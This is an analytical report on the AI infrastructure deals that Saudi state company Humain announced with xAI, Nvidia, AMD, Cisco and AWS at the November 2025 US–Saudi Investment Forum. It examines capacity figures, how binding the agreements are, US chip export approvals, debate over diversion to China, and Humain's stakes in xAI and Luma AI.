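# Humain's deals with xAI, Nvidia, AMD and Cisco at the November 2025 US–Saudi Investment Forum

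## Humain, the Washington forum and the three executives

Humain is a Saudi state-owned artificial intelligence company. It builds data centers, rents out their computing power, and develops AI models and applications. The Public Investment Fund (PIF), Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, launched it in May 2025 with Tareq Amin as chief executive. On 19 November 2025, at the US–Saudi Investment Forum in Washington, Humain announced a data center of more than 500 megawatts with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It also announced a plan for up to 600,000 chips from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and a joint venture with the chipmaker AMD and the network-equipment maker Cisco.

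### Owners and products

PIF owns 51% of Humain, and Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, owns 49%. The two announced the closing of Aramco's purchase on 1 November 2026, as Asharq Al-Awsat reported in *Aramco Acquires 49% Stake in HUMAIN* (2026). Abdel Azim (2026), in *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection*, put Aramco's cash contribution during 2026 at about $2.6 billion, in addition to AI, computing and digital assets. At the time of the November 2025 forum, Aramco had signed only a non-binding term sheet, so Humain was still a PIF company.

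Humain divides its business into data centers, cloud computing, AI models and applications. Its main model is ALLaM, a large language model for Arabic. Kahn (2025), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang earnings call namechecked Saudi AI company Humain*, wrote that Humain designed ALLaM to outdo competitors in Arabic and to avoid culturally and politically sensitive topics. Humain's applications and devices include a chatbot, Humain Chat, as well as the Horizon computers and Humain One software listed in Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026). Humain One lets companies build and supervise AI agents, and Humain sells it in collaboration with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business (HUMAIN, 2026).

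The November deals mostly concern data centers, which Humain plans to build and lease to cloud companies and AI developers. Kahn thought this part of the business was likely to matter most. The commercial case rests on cheap energy, easy permits and quick construction. Saudi planners, who are selling the capacity, expect these advantages to make running AI software 30% cheaper than in the United States, but no large foreign tenant had yet tested that estimate.

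In September 2026, Hancock (2026) reported in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* that Humain planned a total capacity of 1.9 gigawatts (GW; 1 GW is 1,000 megawatts) by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034. Two months later, the PIF–Aramco release gave a 2030 target of 3 GW. Aramco's computing assets may account for some of the increase, though the release gives no breakdown.

### The deals of May 2025

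Humain had already announced two large chip plans before the forum. It announced both on 13 May 2025, during President Donald Trump's visit to Riyadh and about a day after the company's public launch.

In the first of these, NVIDIA (2025) and Humain described data centers with a projected capacity of up to 500 megawatts (MW), to be built over five years and hold "several hundred thousand" GPUs, the type of chip most used to train and run AI models. The first phase was one supercomputer with 18,000 GB300s, chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. If "several hundred thousand" means about 300,000, then 500 MW is about 1.7 kilowatts per chip, and the first phase would need about 30 MW, or 6% of the full capacity. Nvidia labeled its statements about building this infrastructure as forward-looking, the legal term for expectations that a company does not guarantee.

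The AMD plan was also for 500 MW over five years, with a value of up to $10 billion. Humain was to deliver the buildings, power systems and fiber links, while AMD supplied the chips and the software to run them. Accounts differ on who would spend the $10 billion. MEED's *PIF’s Humain and US chipmakers seal multibillion-dollar deals* (2025) describes it as an investment by AMD, whereas *AI Arrives In The Middle East* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kourabi, 2025) treats it as the approximate value of the AMD equipment that Humain planned to deploy, in which case AMD would be making a sale rather than putting up capital.

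MEED called both deals preliminary. Patel and colleagues described the 18,000 GB300s as an order, with deployment to begin in 2026, but thought Humain's exact role, "part cloud provider, part LLM-and-agent shop", was still unclear. In May 2025, Humain had announced 1,000 MW of planned capacity across two suppliers but had named no outside company that would use it.

### Megawatts and kinds of agreement

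A megawatt is a unit of power, used here for the rate at which a site can draw electricity. Developers state a data center's size in megawatts because power usually limits how many chips a site can run, and because chip counts go out of date quickly as each generation does more work than the last. On the day of the forum, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in NVIDIA's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that a one-gigawatt data center has one gigawatt of power whatever the owner installs, so its revenue depends on how much computing each watt yields. A figure in megawatts therefore shows a site's scale and electricity supply, but only roughly indicates how much AI work it can do.

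Saudi Arabia's data centers had a total capacity of 467 MW in the first quarter of 2026, up from 68 MW in 2021, according to official Saudi data that Hancock cited. The xAI project alone would more than double that capacity.

A capacity figure means little without its status. Announced capacity may be only an intention. Capacity is contracted once a customer or supplier has signed binding terms, financed once lenders or shareholders have committed the money, and operating only once the machines are in place, drawing power and doing work. Advanced American chips also need an export approval, which is US government permission to sell controlled chips to a named foreign buyer. A project can reach these stages in almost any order. For example, a company can hold an approval for chips it has not paid for, or have money for a building that no customer has agreed to use.

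The type of agreement matters for the same reason. A purchase contract specifies what the buyer will take, the price and the deadline, and gives each side a remedy if the other backs out. A framework agreement describes intended cooperation and leaves specific projects to later contracts. Either party can usually let it lapse at little cost.

Non-binding agreements can close, as one over Humain's own ownership did. Argaam's *Aramco to acquire minority stake in HUMAIN, PIF retains majority holding* (2025) reported the non-binding term sheet between PIF and Aramco on 28 October 2025. The deal still needed definitive agreements and regulatory approvals, as Middle East AI News' *Aramco to merge AI assets with HUMAIN* noted, and it closed a year and a few days later. PIF and Aramco were both controlled by the Saudi state and had no American chips to license, so a framework between Humain and a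 US company had more ways to stall.

### The visit and the government partnership

Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, Saudi Arabia's prime minister and de facto ruler, met Trump at the White House on 18 November 2025, on his first trip to the United States since 2018. The two governments announced agreements on defense, civil nuclear energy and critical minerals, and Trump approved an arms package that included future deliveries of F-35 fighter jets.

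The crown prince also raised Saudi Arabia's May pledge to invest in the United States from $600 billion to $1 trillion, or "almost $1 trillion" according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the visit. The White House gave no schedule for the money. *‘Yes, it is an ambitious, crazy thing’* (Boak, 2025) reports that Trump told the forum he had asked the crown prince backstage to make it $1.5 trillion, which suggests that the figure was only loosely tied to particular projects. The pledge is also distinct from Humain's budget. The White House described investment in American infrastructure, technology and industry, while Humain's data centers were to be mainly in Saudi Arabia. Boak described the pledge more broadly, as investment with US companies, which might include purchases of American chips, but neither account specifies whether these count.

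Foreign Minister Prince Faisal bin Farhan and Secretary of State Marco Rubio signed the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership, a framework agreement between the two governments. Zawya dates the signing to 18 November, while Digital Policy Alert's *United States and Saudi Arabia announced strategic Artificial Intelligence partnership* dates it to the 19th. According to a State Department statement carried in MLex's *US signs strategic partnership on AI with Saudi Arabia* (2025), the partnership covers the supply of advanced semiconductors, AI applications, infrastructure, national capabilities and investment. The White House, apparently referring to the same document, said an "AI Memorandum of Understanding" would give the kingdom access to American systems while protecting US technology from foreign influence.

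Humain's deals were separate commercial agreements announced alongside the partnership. Al Majalla's *The full list of Saudi–US deals clinched in Washington* puts them under a separate private-sector heading, and the White House fact sheet names neither Humain nor any chip company. The partnership did not oblige xAI to rent buildings or Nvidia to ship chips. Export controls connected the deals to the partnership, because Nvidia needed US permission to deliver its advanced chips to Humain. The Commerce Department approved a first batch that same week.

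### Amin, Huang and Musk

The forum took place at the Kennedy Center, where Trump and the crown prince were the main speakers. The program ranged from energy and finance to health and manufacturing, but AI dominated. Huang and Musk appeared on stage together before the two leaders spoke, and Musk announced the xAI data center there, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI to Build 500 Megawatt Data Center in Saudi Arabia* (2025) reported.

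Amin, a Jordanian-American and former Aramco executive, was the buyer and builder. *The ‘Switzerland’ of AI* (Martin, 2026) presents him as candid that Saudi Arabia is making an audacious bet on joining the United States and China as an AI superpower. At the forum he described the company as a way to combine Saudi energy with American technology, and said, "Yes, it is an ambitious, crazy thing." His job was to find sites, power, chips, money and then customers, which the May plans had lacked. xAI could become an anchor customer, one that commits to a large share of a data center's capacity before it opens. Such a commitment makes it much easier to borrow for construction. It would also matter for Amin's longer-term plan to list Humain's shares in Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029.

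Huang's company, Nvidia, was to supply chips for both the xAI data center and the sites in Humain's own plan. He told investors that each gigawatt of data center brings Nvidia about $30 billion in the Blackwell generation. At that rate, a fully built 500 MW site would bring in about $15 billion. The deals also widened Nvidia's market beyond the big American cloud companies at a time when its forecast assumed no sales of data center computing chips to China. Huang said that customers' financing "is up to them" and that each country would fund its own infrastructure. On stage he spoke less about the xAI project than about other work with Humain. Argaam's *xAI, NVIDIA, HUMAIN to build 500- MW data center in Saudi Arabia* (2025) reported his remarks on Omniverse, Nvidia's software for training robots in simulation, which Humain was to deploy in factories and warehouses, and on supercomputers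 in Saudi Arabia that would simulate quantum computers.

A few hours later, Nvidia executives named Humain three times on the company's quarterly earnings call. The transcript attributes two of the mentions to Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, and one to Huang, though Kahn credited all three to Huang. Kress listed Humain's agreements with AWS and with xAI among the day's infrastructure projects. Huang, speaking of Musk and xAI, said that "we were able to bring that opportunity to Saudi Arabia", so that Humain could host xAI. By his account, Nvidia had introduced two of its customers to each other, and it stood to sell the chips whichever of them paid.

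Kress also mentioned the wider Saudi agreement, without naming Humain, when an analyst asked whether Nvidia's forecast of $500 billion in 2025 and 2026 sales of its two newest chip generations could rise. She said the company would probably take more orders, and gave as an example the 400,000 to 600,000 GPUs over three years in that day's announcement. She presented these as possible business on top of the forecast, not as a sale. *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (NPR, November 2026) reported that Nvidia had reinstated Huang as chief executive on 23 November 2026, less than two weeks after his resignation.

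Musk was both a prospective customer and a co-developer. Kress told investors that xAI and Humain would "jointly develop" a network of data centers with the 500 MW facility as its flagship. The project appealed to xAI because it could expand using someone else's land, power supply and, at least partly, capital. xAI was already building on this scale at home. Kress called its Colossus 2 site the world's first gigawatt-scale data center, which would make it about twice as large as the Saudi project. Humain also took a stake in xAI.

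Much of what Musk said on stage had little to do with Saudi Arabia. He predicted that AI and robots would end poverty and make work optional and money "irrelevant". Huang went only as far as saying that "everybody's jobs will be different." Musk said the project would total 500 MW, the figure that made the headlines, with a first phase of 50 MW.

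## What the companies announced on 19 November 2025

### The xAI data center

Musk's announcement was based on a framework agreement between xAI and Humain. HUMAIN (2025) called the agreement the foundation for a long-term effort to design, build and operate low-cost GPU data centers in Saudi Arabia. The companies "will jointly develop" a network of these data centers around a flagship site of more than 500 MW. Humain did not give the number or size of the other sites. The flagship would be xAI's first large computing site outside the United States, adding to the clusters it already runs there.

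Under the agreement, the companies also plan to deploy Grok, xAI's family of AI models, across Saudi Arabia, partly by building it into Humain One. Both described the result as a "unified national AI layer" for every public and private body in the country, but they named no ministry that had signed up, no number of users and no start date. xAI seems to have cared more about this half of the deal. Its *Grok goes Global with KSA* (2025) omits the 500 MW figure and names the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia as a party to the agreement alongside Humain.

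Neither xAI nor Humain published a price, a site, a source of finance or an opening date. Three days later, Oladimeji (2025) noted in *xAI and Humain to Build 500MW Saudi Arabia Data Center* that the location was still unknown. The companies' releases on the deal do not name the chips either. Bloomberg Law reported that Musk said on stage that they would come from Nvidia, and Humain confirmed this in a separate release with Nvidia. The closest anyone came to giving a price was when Musk joked that a site 1,000 times larger would have to wait because it would cost "eight bazillion, trillion dollars". He had just briefly mixed up megawatts and gigawatts, according to Newsio's *Elon Musk’s xAI will be first customer for Nvidia-backed data center* (2025), which reported the remark.

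The 50 MW figure for the first phase also comes from the on-stage discussion and appears in neither release. Argaam credited it to Musk. In the transcript in Wallstreetcn's *Elon Musk and Jensen Huang discuss* (2025), which was translated into Chinese and back into English, the host, Saudi communications minister Abdullah Alswaha, gives the figure while Musk is still introducing the project. His own ministry, the Saudi Ministry of Communications and Information Technology, mentioned only the 500 MW in *Elon Musk and Jensen Huang Announce Supercomputing Projects and Advanced Technologies* (2025). Jones (2025), in *MBS’ visit heralds in tech deals*, described 50 MW as the starting point and 500 MW as an ambition, which is probably the fairest short description of the project.

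It is also unclear whether xAI would be a tenant or a part-owner. *xAI holds talks with Humane to lease data centres in Saudi Arabia* (bne IntelliNews, July 2025) relayed a Bloomberg report that xAI was in preliminary talks to lease capacity. Humain was offering several gigawatts, and another company was offering a 200 MW site that could open sooner. Under a lease, Humain would raise the money for the building and xAI would pay rent. "Jointly develop" could mean that xAI would put up capital too, or only that its engineers would help design the site. Humain's account fits the second reading better, because it said Humain would contribute the design, construction and operation of the infrastructure, and xAI would contribute its models and its skill in running large clusters. Huang also spoke of Humain building a data center "for Elon".

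### Up to 600,000 Nvidia chips in two countries

In its release on the Nvidia deal, HUMAIN (2025) announced plans to deploy up to 600,000 Nvidia GPUs, including GB300s, in Saudi Arabia and the United States over three years. The only lower figure, 400,000, came from Kress on the earnings call.

The November plan gives a more definite number of chips than the plan NVIDIA and Humain announced in May, shortens the period from five years to three, and adds a second country, but it includes no power figure. The May plan works out to roughly 1.7 kilowatts per chip, and at that rate 600,000 chips would need about 1 GW. However, if Humain already meant 600,000 when it announced "several hundred thousand" in May, that rate is too high, and only the deadline and the geography changed.

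Humain did not say whether the 600,000 includes the chips from May. Press accounts suggest that it does. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA* presents the November plan as a revision of the earlier one with American sites added, and Newsio treated 600,000 as the number of GPUs in the 500 MW project from May. Humain called the partnership "expanded". The safest reading is that Humain enlarged a single plan. It also did not disclose the price, the split between the two countries or whether it would buy all the chips itself.

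The American part involves Global AI, a young New York company that builds data centers for customers who want tight control over their data. In its release on the partnership, HUMAIN (2025) wrote that the two companies "plan to deliver" large-scale capacity in the United States. The planned campus would use liquid-cooled Nvidia systems, have no connection to outside networks, and serve businesses, public bodies and AI developers. The companies did not give its power capacity, chip count, location, cost or date.

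Two weeks later, Global AI (2025) wrote in its own announcement that the companies "are building" the campus, but it gave none of the missing details. It reported a first delivery of GB300 systems, but to a New York data center it already owned. Nvidia, which had chips to sell, also had a financial interest in Humain's American partner because it had joined Global AI's latest funding round.

Humain called this its first expansion into the United States. However, AMD and Humain had already described a planned network of AMD-based computing centers "stretching from the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia to the United States" in May (AMD, 2025).

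The rest of the Nvidia deal is software. Humain is to use Nemotron, Nvidia's family of open AI models, to train Humain Chat, which runs on ALLaM. The May plan already included Omniverse for manufacturers, logistics firms and energy companies to build digital twins, detailed software copies of physical sites. The November version extends it to aviation, smart cities and the "giga-projects", Saudi Arabia's largest development schemes. Neither company gave a value or a date for this work.

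### The joint venture with AMD and Cisco

The companies gave more detail about the AMD and Cisco deal than about the others, especially on ownership. AMD, Cisco and Humain announced "plans to establish" a joint venture, with all three as founding investors (AMD, 2025). The first phase was to be 100 MW, using AMD's MI450 chips and Cisco's networking equipment in Humain's buildings. The venture was to reach up to 1 GW by 2030, a target that AMD (2026) repeated the following August, and the partners had a "shared ambition" to expand to several gigawatts.

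The companies expected the joint venture to "begin operations in 2026". Jones took this to mean 100 MW of capacity that year, but the phrase may refer only to the start of the business. In Reuters' *Exclusive-AMD, Cisco and Saudi's Humain launch AI joint venture* (2025), Amin said the partners planned to build the first stage in 2026 and had not yet started. He added that it would run entirely on renewable energy. The partners did not name a site or give a firm opening date for the first 100 MW.

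Amin, AMD's chief executive Lisa Su and Cisco's chief executive Chuck Robbins told Reuters the day before the forum that Humain leads the venture, and that AMD and Cisco hold minority stakes and share in its profit and loss. They did not disclose the size of the stakes or how much each company would invest. Kruppa reported in *Saudi Arabia, Looking Homeward in AI Buildout, Taps Cisco and AMD* that both American companies were contributing cash, and quoted Amin as wanting "a considerable sum" of the capital to come from outside investors.

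AMD and Cisco are also the venture's exclusive technology partners, so they will sell equipment to a company they partly own. They gain as shareholders if the venture buys cheaply and fills its buildings, but they also gain as suppliers from every chip and switch it buys, even if customers don't turn up. If AMD owned 10% of the venture and the venture paid $100 million too much for AMD's chips, AMD would receive the extra $100 million and bear about $10 million of the cost as an owner. Humain, the largest shareholder, would bear most of the rest, and exclusivity would keep the venture from asking Nvidia for a rival offer.

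The arrangement still has advantages for Humain. Unlike ordinary suppliers, AMD and Cisco would share their customer's losses. Robbins also said that Cisco's sales force would help sell the capacity.

The companies gave little evidence of demand. They cited a Cisco survey in which 91% of Saudi organizations planned to deploy AI agents but only 29% had robust GPU capacity, and Amin spoke of a market of roughly 4.5 billion people across Asia, Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Neither number measures how much computing anyone would pay for. Amin offered better evidence when he named a customer for the whole first phase, the video-generation startup Luma AI.

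### Amazon's accelerators in Riyadh

AWS and Humain announced plans to "provide, deploy and manage" up to 150,000 accelerators (chips specialized for AI work) in a Riyadh facility called the AI Zone. It was the only data center project announced that day with a named city. According to Amazon, the site will have Nvidia GB300s and Amazon's own Trainium chips.

In its release with Nvidia, HUMAIN described the same chips as "up to 150,000 NVIDIA GPUs", and Kahn also counted them all as Nvidia's. Amazon's description is more reliable because AWS is to run the site and because Kress, who had reason to claim all 150,000 accelerators for Nvidia, told investors only that they would include GB300s, according to the NVIDIA transcript. None of the companies published a breakdown of the chips by maker.

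Amazon gave no power figure, price or opening date. Alswaha told the forum that the project would start at 100 MW and aim for 1 GW. At 1.7 kW per chip, 150,000 accelerators would need about 250 MW, more than the first phase but far less than the goal. The chip count and the power figures therefore probably refer to different stages of the project, although Trainium chips may need more or less than 1.7 kW each.

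Amazon linked the AI Zone to a May 2025 plan under which the two companies would invest more than $5 billion in AI infrastructure, AWS services and training in Saudi Arabia. It did not say how much of that would go to the new site. Amin praised the deal's "groundbreaking commercial model" without describing it. AWS also became Humain's preferred AI partner, and Humain is to resell AWS services, including Bedrock, a platform that gives customers access to many companies' AI models. AWS said it would train 100,000 Saudi citizens in cloud computing and generative AI.

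### Why the totals cannot be added

The figures below are all announced capacity. Those with an asterisk come from remarks at the forum and not from a company release.

| Project | Announced scale | First phase | Chips | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI flagship site | More than 500 MW | 50 MW* | Nvidia | None given |
| Nvidia plan | Up to 600,000 GPUs | None given for the whole plan | Nvidia, including GB300s | Three years |
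| Global AI campus | None given | None given | Nvidia | None given |
| AMD–Cisco joint venture | Up to 1 GW | 100 MW | AMD MI450 | Operations from 2026, 1 GW by 2030 |
| AWS AI Zone | Up to 150,000 accelerators; goal of 1 GW* | 100 MW* | Nvidia and Trainium | None given |

The 600,000 figure counts Nvidia chips, and the xAI, Global AI and AWS deals cover projects that would use such chips. Humain named all three partners in the title of its Nvidia release and described their projects in the text. But it called the xAI and AWS agreements parallel or related announcements and never said which of their chips count toward the 600,000.

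By a rough calculation, adding the three announcements together gives 1,050,000 chips, when there might be only 600,000. At 1.7 kilowatts per chip, a 500 MW site for xAI would hold about 300,000 GPUs. If the AI Zone had 150,000 more, all from Nvidia, the two projects would use 450,000 of the 600,000 and leave 150,000 for the United States and everything else. If AWS buys its chips separately, the overlap is smaller.

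The 18,000 GB300s that Humain announced in May as the first phase of its Nvidia plan are the clearest case of double counting. In November, Humain named xAI as its partner in launching the same cluster, so these chips could be counted in the May total, in xAI's project and in the 600,000. Their roughly 30 MW would fit within xAI's 50 MW first phase.

The AMD and Cisco venture does not use Nvidia's chips, so it can be counted separately from the Nvidia plan. It may overlap with AMD's 500 MW plan from May, however. Both run to 2030, and Reuters described the joint venture as a byproduct of the May deals, so its 1 GW target probably includes the 500 MW.

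Another figure from the same week is the 2 GW planned for Project Halo, a Humain cluster in Saudi Arabia. Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised AMD on its investment in Luma AI, described Luma as a future customer of Project Halo. Luma is also the joint venture's first customer, so adding the 2 GW to the venture's 1 GW may count some capacity twice.

The first phases are easier to add up because the xAI, AWS and joint venture projects appear to be separate. They total 250 MW, a tenth of the 2.5 GW planned for all three.

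None of the companies put a dollar value on any of the five deals. Jones reported that the crown prince said $50 billion of the $1 trillion investment pledge could come from building AI infrastructure in the kingdom. This suggests that he counted at least some spending on Saudi data centers, presumably for American equipment, as investment in the United States.

### What the wording commits the companies to

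An "up to" figure sets a maximum but no minimum. Humain could install 20,000 Nvidia chips in three years, then stop, and still have deployed "up to 600,000". The wording of the releases also varies in firmness. Humain and Global AI "plan to deliver" capacity, and AMD and Cisco announced an "intent to include" their products in the first phase. Humain and xAI "will jointly develop" their data centers, which sounds firmer, but the phrase describes a framework agreement. Two months later, Humain used the same term for a financing arrangement with a Saudi state fund that was explicitly non-binding, according to w.media's *HUMAIN and Infra announce strategic financing Framework Agreement for AI infrastructure development* (2026). The xAI agreement may have been stricter, but the term "framework agreement" doesn't show that it was.

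Humain ended its releases with a short warning that actual results "may differ materially" from its expectations and that it had no duty to update them. AMD and Cisco gave more detailed warnings. AMD listed "the expected timing and formation of the joint venture" among its forward-looking statements, so the creation of the company was itself a forecast. The risks AMD named included export rules, licensing requirements, the loss of a significant customer and shortages of essential equipment.

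Such warnings are weak evidence that a deal is in doubt. A 1995 US law gives listed companies some protection from investor lawsuits when a properly labeled forecast turns out wrong, so their lawyers attach similar text to announcements of firm contracts too. AMD's list is more useful for showing what remained undecided.

The releases are good evidence that the partners had agreed to work together and had particular products in mind. AMD, Cisco and Amazon are listed companies and would have had to answer to their shareholders if they had invented a partnership. But an announcement cannot prove that Humain had ordered chips, that a bank had lent money or that Washington had allowed the exports. The evidence for those steps would be purchase orders, loan agreements and export licenses. Amin told Reuters on the eve of the forum that construction of the buildings had not begun.

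## The export approval, the investments and the loans

### Permission to buy 35,000 chips

The US Commerce Department approved a first batch of chips on the day of the forum. It authorized Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. G42, an AI company backed by the government of Abu Dhabi in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), received an approval of the same size.

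Humain's allowance is about 6% of the 600,000 chips in its plan with Nvidia. It would cover the first 18,000 GB300s almost twice over, but less than a quarter of the 150,000 accelerators planned for the AWS site in Riyadh. AWS may hold or seek its own licenses. Free Malaysia Today's *US authorises export of advanced semiconductors to companies in Saudi, UAE* (2025) put the value of 35,000 GB300s at roughly $1 billion, or about $29,000 each. Leber (2025), in *Can Trump’s AI diplomacy succeed, or is it doomed to fail?*, described the crown prince's $50 billion figure for AI infrastructure as a potential purchase of American chips. That figure is about 50 times the value of the 35,000 GB300s.

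The limit applies to computing power, as Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) explained, so Humain could buy more chips if they were less powerful. The department did not say whether AMD's chips count toward the limit. If they do, the joint venture with AMD and Cisco would have to share the allowance with the Nvidia plan. If they don't, the venture would need a separate approval.

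Some accounts give much larger numbers. ECFR's *Trump's AI thaw* says Saudi Arabia and the UAE gained permission to import hundreds of thousands of Blackwell chips a year. That figure is closer to a preliminary 2025 US–UAE agreement than to anything the department announced for Humain.

The approval depends on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department did not publish. According to Pietsch's *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (2025), the department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, was still discussing them with both companies when the news came out. In a January 2026 memo for the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, Mohammed Soliman supported the sales but called the requirements vague. He wanted public standards for physical security, cybersecurity and leak prevention, and a defined time between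 approval and delivery.

No further approval for Humain seems to have become public by early December 2026. The department usually keeps individual licenses confidential, so Humain or its suppliers may hold others.

In July 2026 the Commerce Department put the UAE in a group of countries that face fewer export restrictions, mostly NATO members and other US allies. Freifeld reported in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026) that G42 and several American companies, including Amazon and xAI, no longer need licenses for AI chips there. Saudi Arabia is not in that group. It has long belonged to another, D:4, and the department restored its older license requirement for D:4 countries in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). xAI can therefore install chips in Abu Dhabi with less paperwork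 than in Riyadh, which weakens one of Humain's selling points, quick construction.

Soliman told Hancock that Humain was seeking outside investors partly to prepare for an arrangement like G42's, in which American ownership might help a Gulf company keep access to chips. Aramco's purchase did not advance that plan because it brought in no American owner.

### How much power the chips would need

Comparing the approval with the announced data centers requires an estimate of the power each chip uses. Humain gave better figures for this in October 2026, when it announced an expansion with Nvidia of up to 84 MW for about 27,000 GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). The expansion has two parts, 14 MW for about 6,000 GPUs (2.3 kW each) and 70 MW for about 21,000 (3.3 kW each). The lower rate presumably applies to the Blackwell chips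 due first, and the higher one to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation.

All the power totals below are estimates.

| Assumed power per chip | 35,000 approved chips | 600,000 planned chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 kW, from the May 2025 plan | 60 MW | 1.0 GW |
| 2.0 kW, from Soliman's figure of 500,000 chips per GW | 70 MW | 1.2 GW |
| 2.3 kW, from the smaller part of the October plan | 80 MW | 1.4 GW |
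| 3.3 kW, from the larger part of the October plan | 115 MW | 2.0 GW |

The October rates are the most useful because Humain gave both the power and the number of chips, while the May rate depends on a guessed chip count. 80 MW is probably a closer estimate for the approval than 115 MW, because the department counted in GB300s and a more powerful chip would use up the allowance faster. Some of the remaining difference may come from cooling, which only some developers include in a site's megawatts.

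At the October rates, xAI's 500 MW flagship site would hold roughly 150,000 to 215,000 chips, fewer than at the May ratio. The approved chips would more than fill the 50 MW first phase, but at most about a quarter of the full site.

The October plan may exceed the approved limit. If its 21,000 larger chips are Vera Rubins and each counts as more than about 1.7 GB300s, they alone would exceed it. But some of these chips may be for an American customer with its own license.

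### The security dispute

Soliman argues that the sales keep the Gulf on American technology as its data centers grow. He considers 35,000 chips a modest number but thinks the approval created a legal route for much larger sales. American AI companies could then serve Asia and Africa from sites that Washington had vetted. The United States would also have more computing power for its competition with China, which he regards as a contest over total capacity.

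Recent history partly supports this argument. According to ECFR, earlier American limits halted or delayed major Gulf projects, and Chinese suppliers then offered AI platforms with few or no restrictions on their use. Refusing a sale therefore doesn't guarantee that Saudi Arabia goes without AI. But supplying hundreds of thousands of chips as good as the GB300 is much harder than offering a platform, and it is not obvious that China could have done so.

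Critics worry first that the chips or their computing power could end up with Chinese users. Kahn reported that some national security experts had raised this concern about Humain because Saudi Arabia has agreements with China on the transfer of defense technology. He also noted that Aramco and other Saudi companies had spoken openly about using Chinese AI models such as DeepSeek. This is more relevant to Humain now that Aramco is a part-owner.

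The DeepSeek point is fairly weak evidence of diversion, because anyone can download DeepSeek's open models and run them on their own machines without sending chips to China. It does count against the idea that selling American hardware keeps a country using American AI, since a Saudi company could run Chinese models on Nvidia chips.

Alasdair Phillips-Robins of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace raised a different objection, warning in remarks reported by The Decoder that the United States might lose control over the future of AI to political systems it could not trust. Security inspections don't resolve this concern, which would remain even if every chip stayed in Riyadh. A supporter could reply that Humain will keep needing new chips because they age quickly, so Washington will have regular chances to refuse further sales. That leverage would shrink if Saudi Arabia received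 the same license-free treatment as the UAE.

Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) made a related complaint about the UAE decision in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, where they found it unclear what the United States had received in return. Senator Elizabeth Warren also objected to that decision, citing reported concerns about diversion to China, though she was speaking of G42 and another Emirati company, not Humain.

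Analysts agree more about oversight. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a paper from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, argues that the Saudi and Emirati deals need formal governance and oversight to produce a lasting advantage. Soliman, who is much more enthusiastic about the sales, also wants Washington to publish its rules. Unless it does, outsiders cannot know what compliance would involve, let alone check whether Humain is complying.

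A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses one route for diversion. It requires exporters to get a license if they know that their chips will go to a data center providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents this as a way to stop companies from getting around export restrictions by renting chips in third countries. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which a few hundred GB300s would probably exceed. The rule also covers a data center that takes on Chinese customers after its chips have arrived. Humain could still serve small Chinese clients, but renting a large cluster to a Chinese company would put its chip supply at risk.

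Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) describes approvals for about 26 times as many chips as Humain's approval covers, though probably less powerful ones. Strict limits on Saudi Arabia for fear of leaks to China are harder to justify when China can buy so many chips directly. The remaining case for limits is strongest for the newest chips.

Huang told a Senate hearing in December 2026 that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). His remark was not about Humain.

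### Humain's $3 billion in xAI

Humain's largest known payment to any of its forum partners was a $3 billion investment in xAI, which it made as part of a $20 billion funding round and announced in February 2026. Semafor's *Saudi’s HUMAIN invests $3B in Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reported that Humain's holding became SpaceX shares because SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, had just taken over xAI. EnterpriseAM, citing Bloomberg's estimate, put the stake at 0.24% of a combined company worth $1.25 trillion. That stake would be worth $3 billion, so on paper Humain neither gained nor lost in the exchange.

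Humain called itself a "significant" minority shareholder in xAI. Its 0.24% stake in SpaceX is too small to give it much say over where Musk's companies build. Semafor wrote that the investment builds on the plan for a 500 MW data center. However, owning shares does not oblige xAI to rent anything, and neither company has published a lease commitment tied to the investment.

The payment is also large relative to Humain's finances, exceeding the $2.6 billion in cash that Aramco was to contribute during 2026. If xAI spent the money on its American data centers, Saudi capital would help build capacity there that Humain had hoped to attract to Saudi Arabia.

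### Luma AI and the problem of funding one's own customers

Humain's investment in Luma AI, a video-generation startup, has a closer connection to Saudi data centers. Humain led a $900 million funding round, announced alongside the forum deals, that valued Luma at $4 billion. AMD and existing investors, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, also took part, according to EnterpriseAM.

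Luma is to take the joint venture's first 100 MW and be the anchor customer for Project Halo, whose first gigawatt Amin hoped to have online by 2030. The companies have not published the price, length or start date of Luma's commitment. Amin's statement is therefore the only basis for counting the 100 MW as contracted, and there is no way to tell how much Luma would owe if it withdrew.

The computing capacity is very large for a company of Luma's size. Huang's figure of $30 billion per gigawatt implies about $3 billion of equipment for 100 MW of Nvidia's Blackwell systems. AMD may charge less, but if its price were similar and the venture recovered the cost over five years, Luma would have to pay about $600 million a year before buildings, electricity or any profit, which would use up the whole $900 million in 18 months. This rough estimate suggests that Luma will need much higher revenue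 or more investment to use all the capacity set aside for it.

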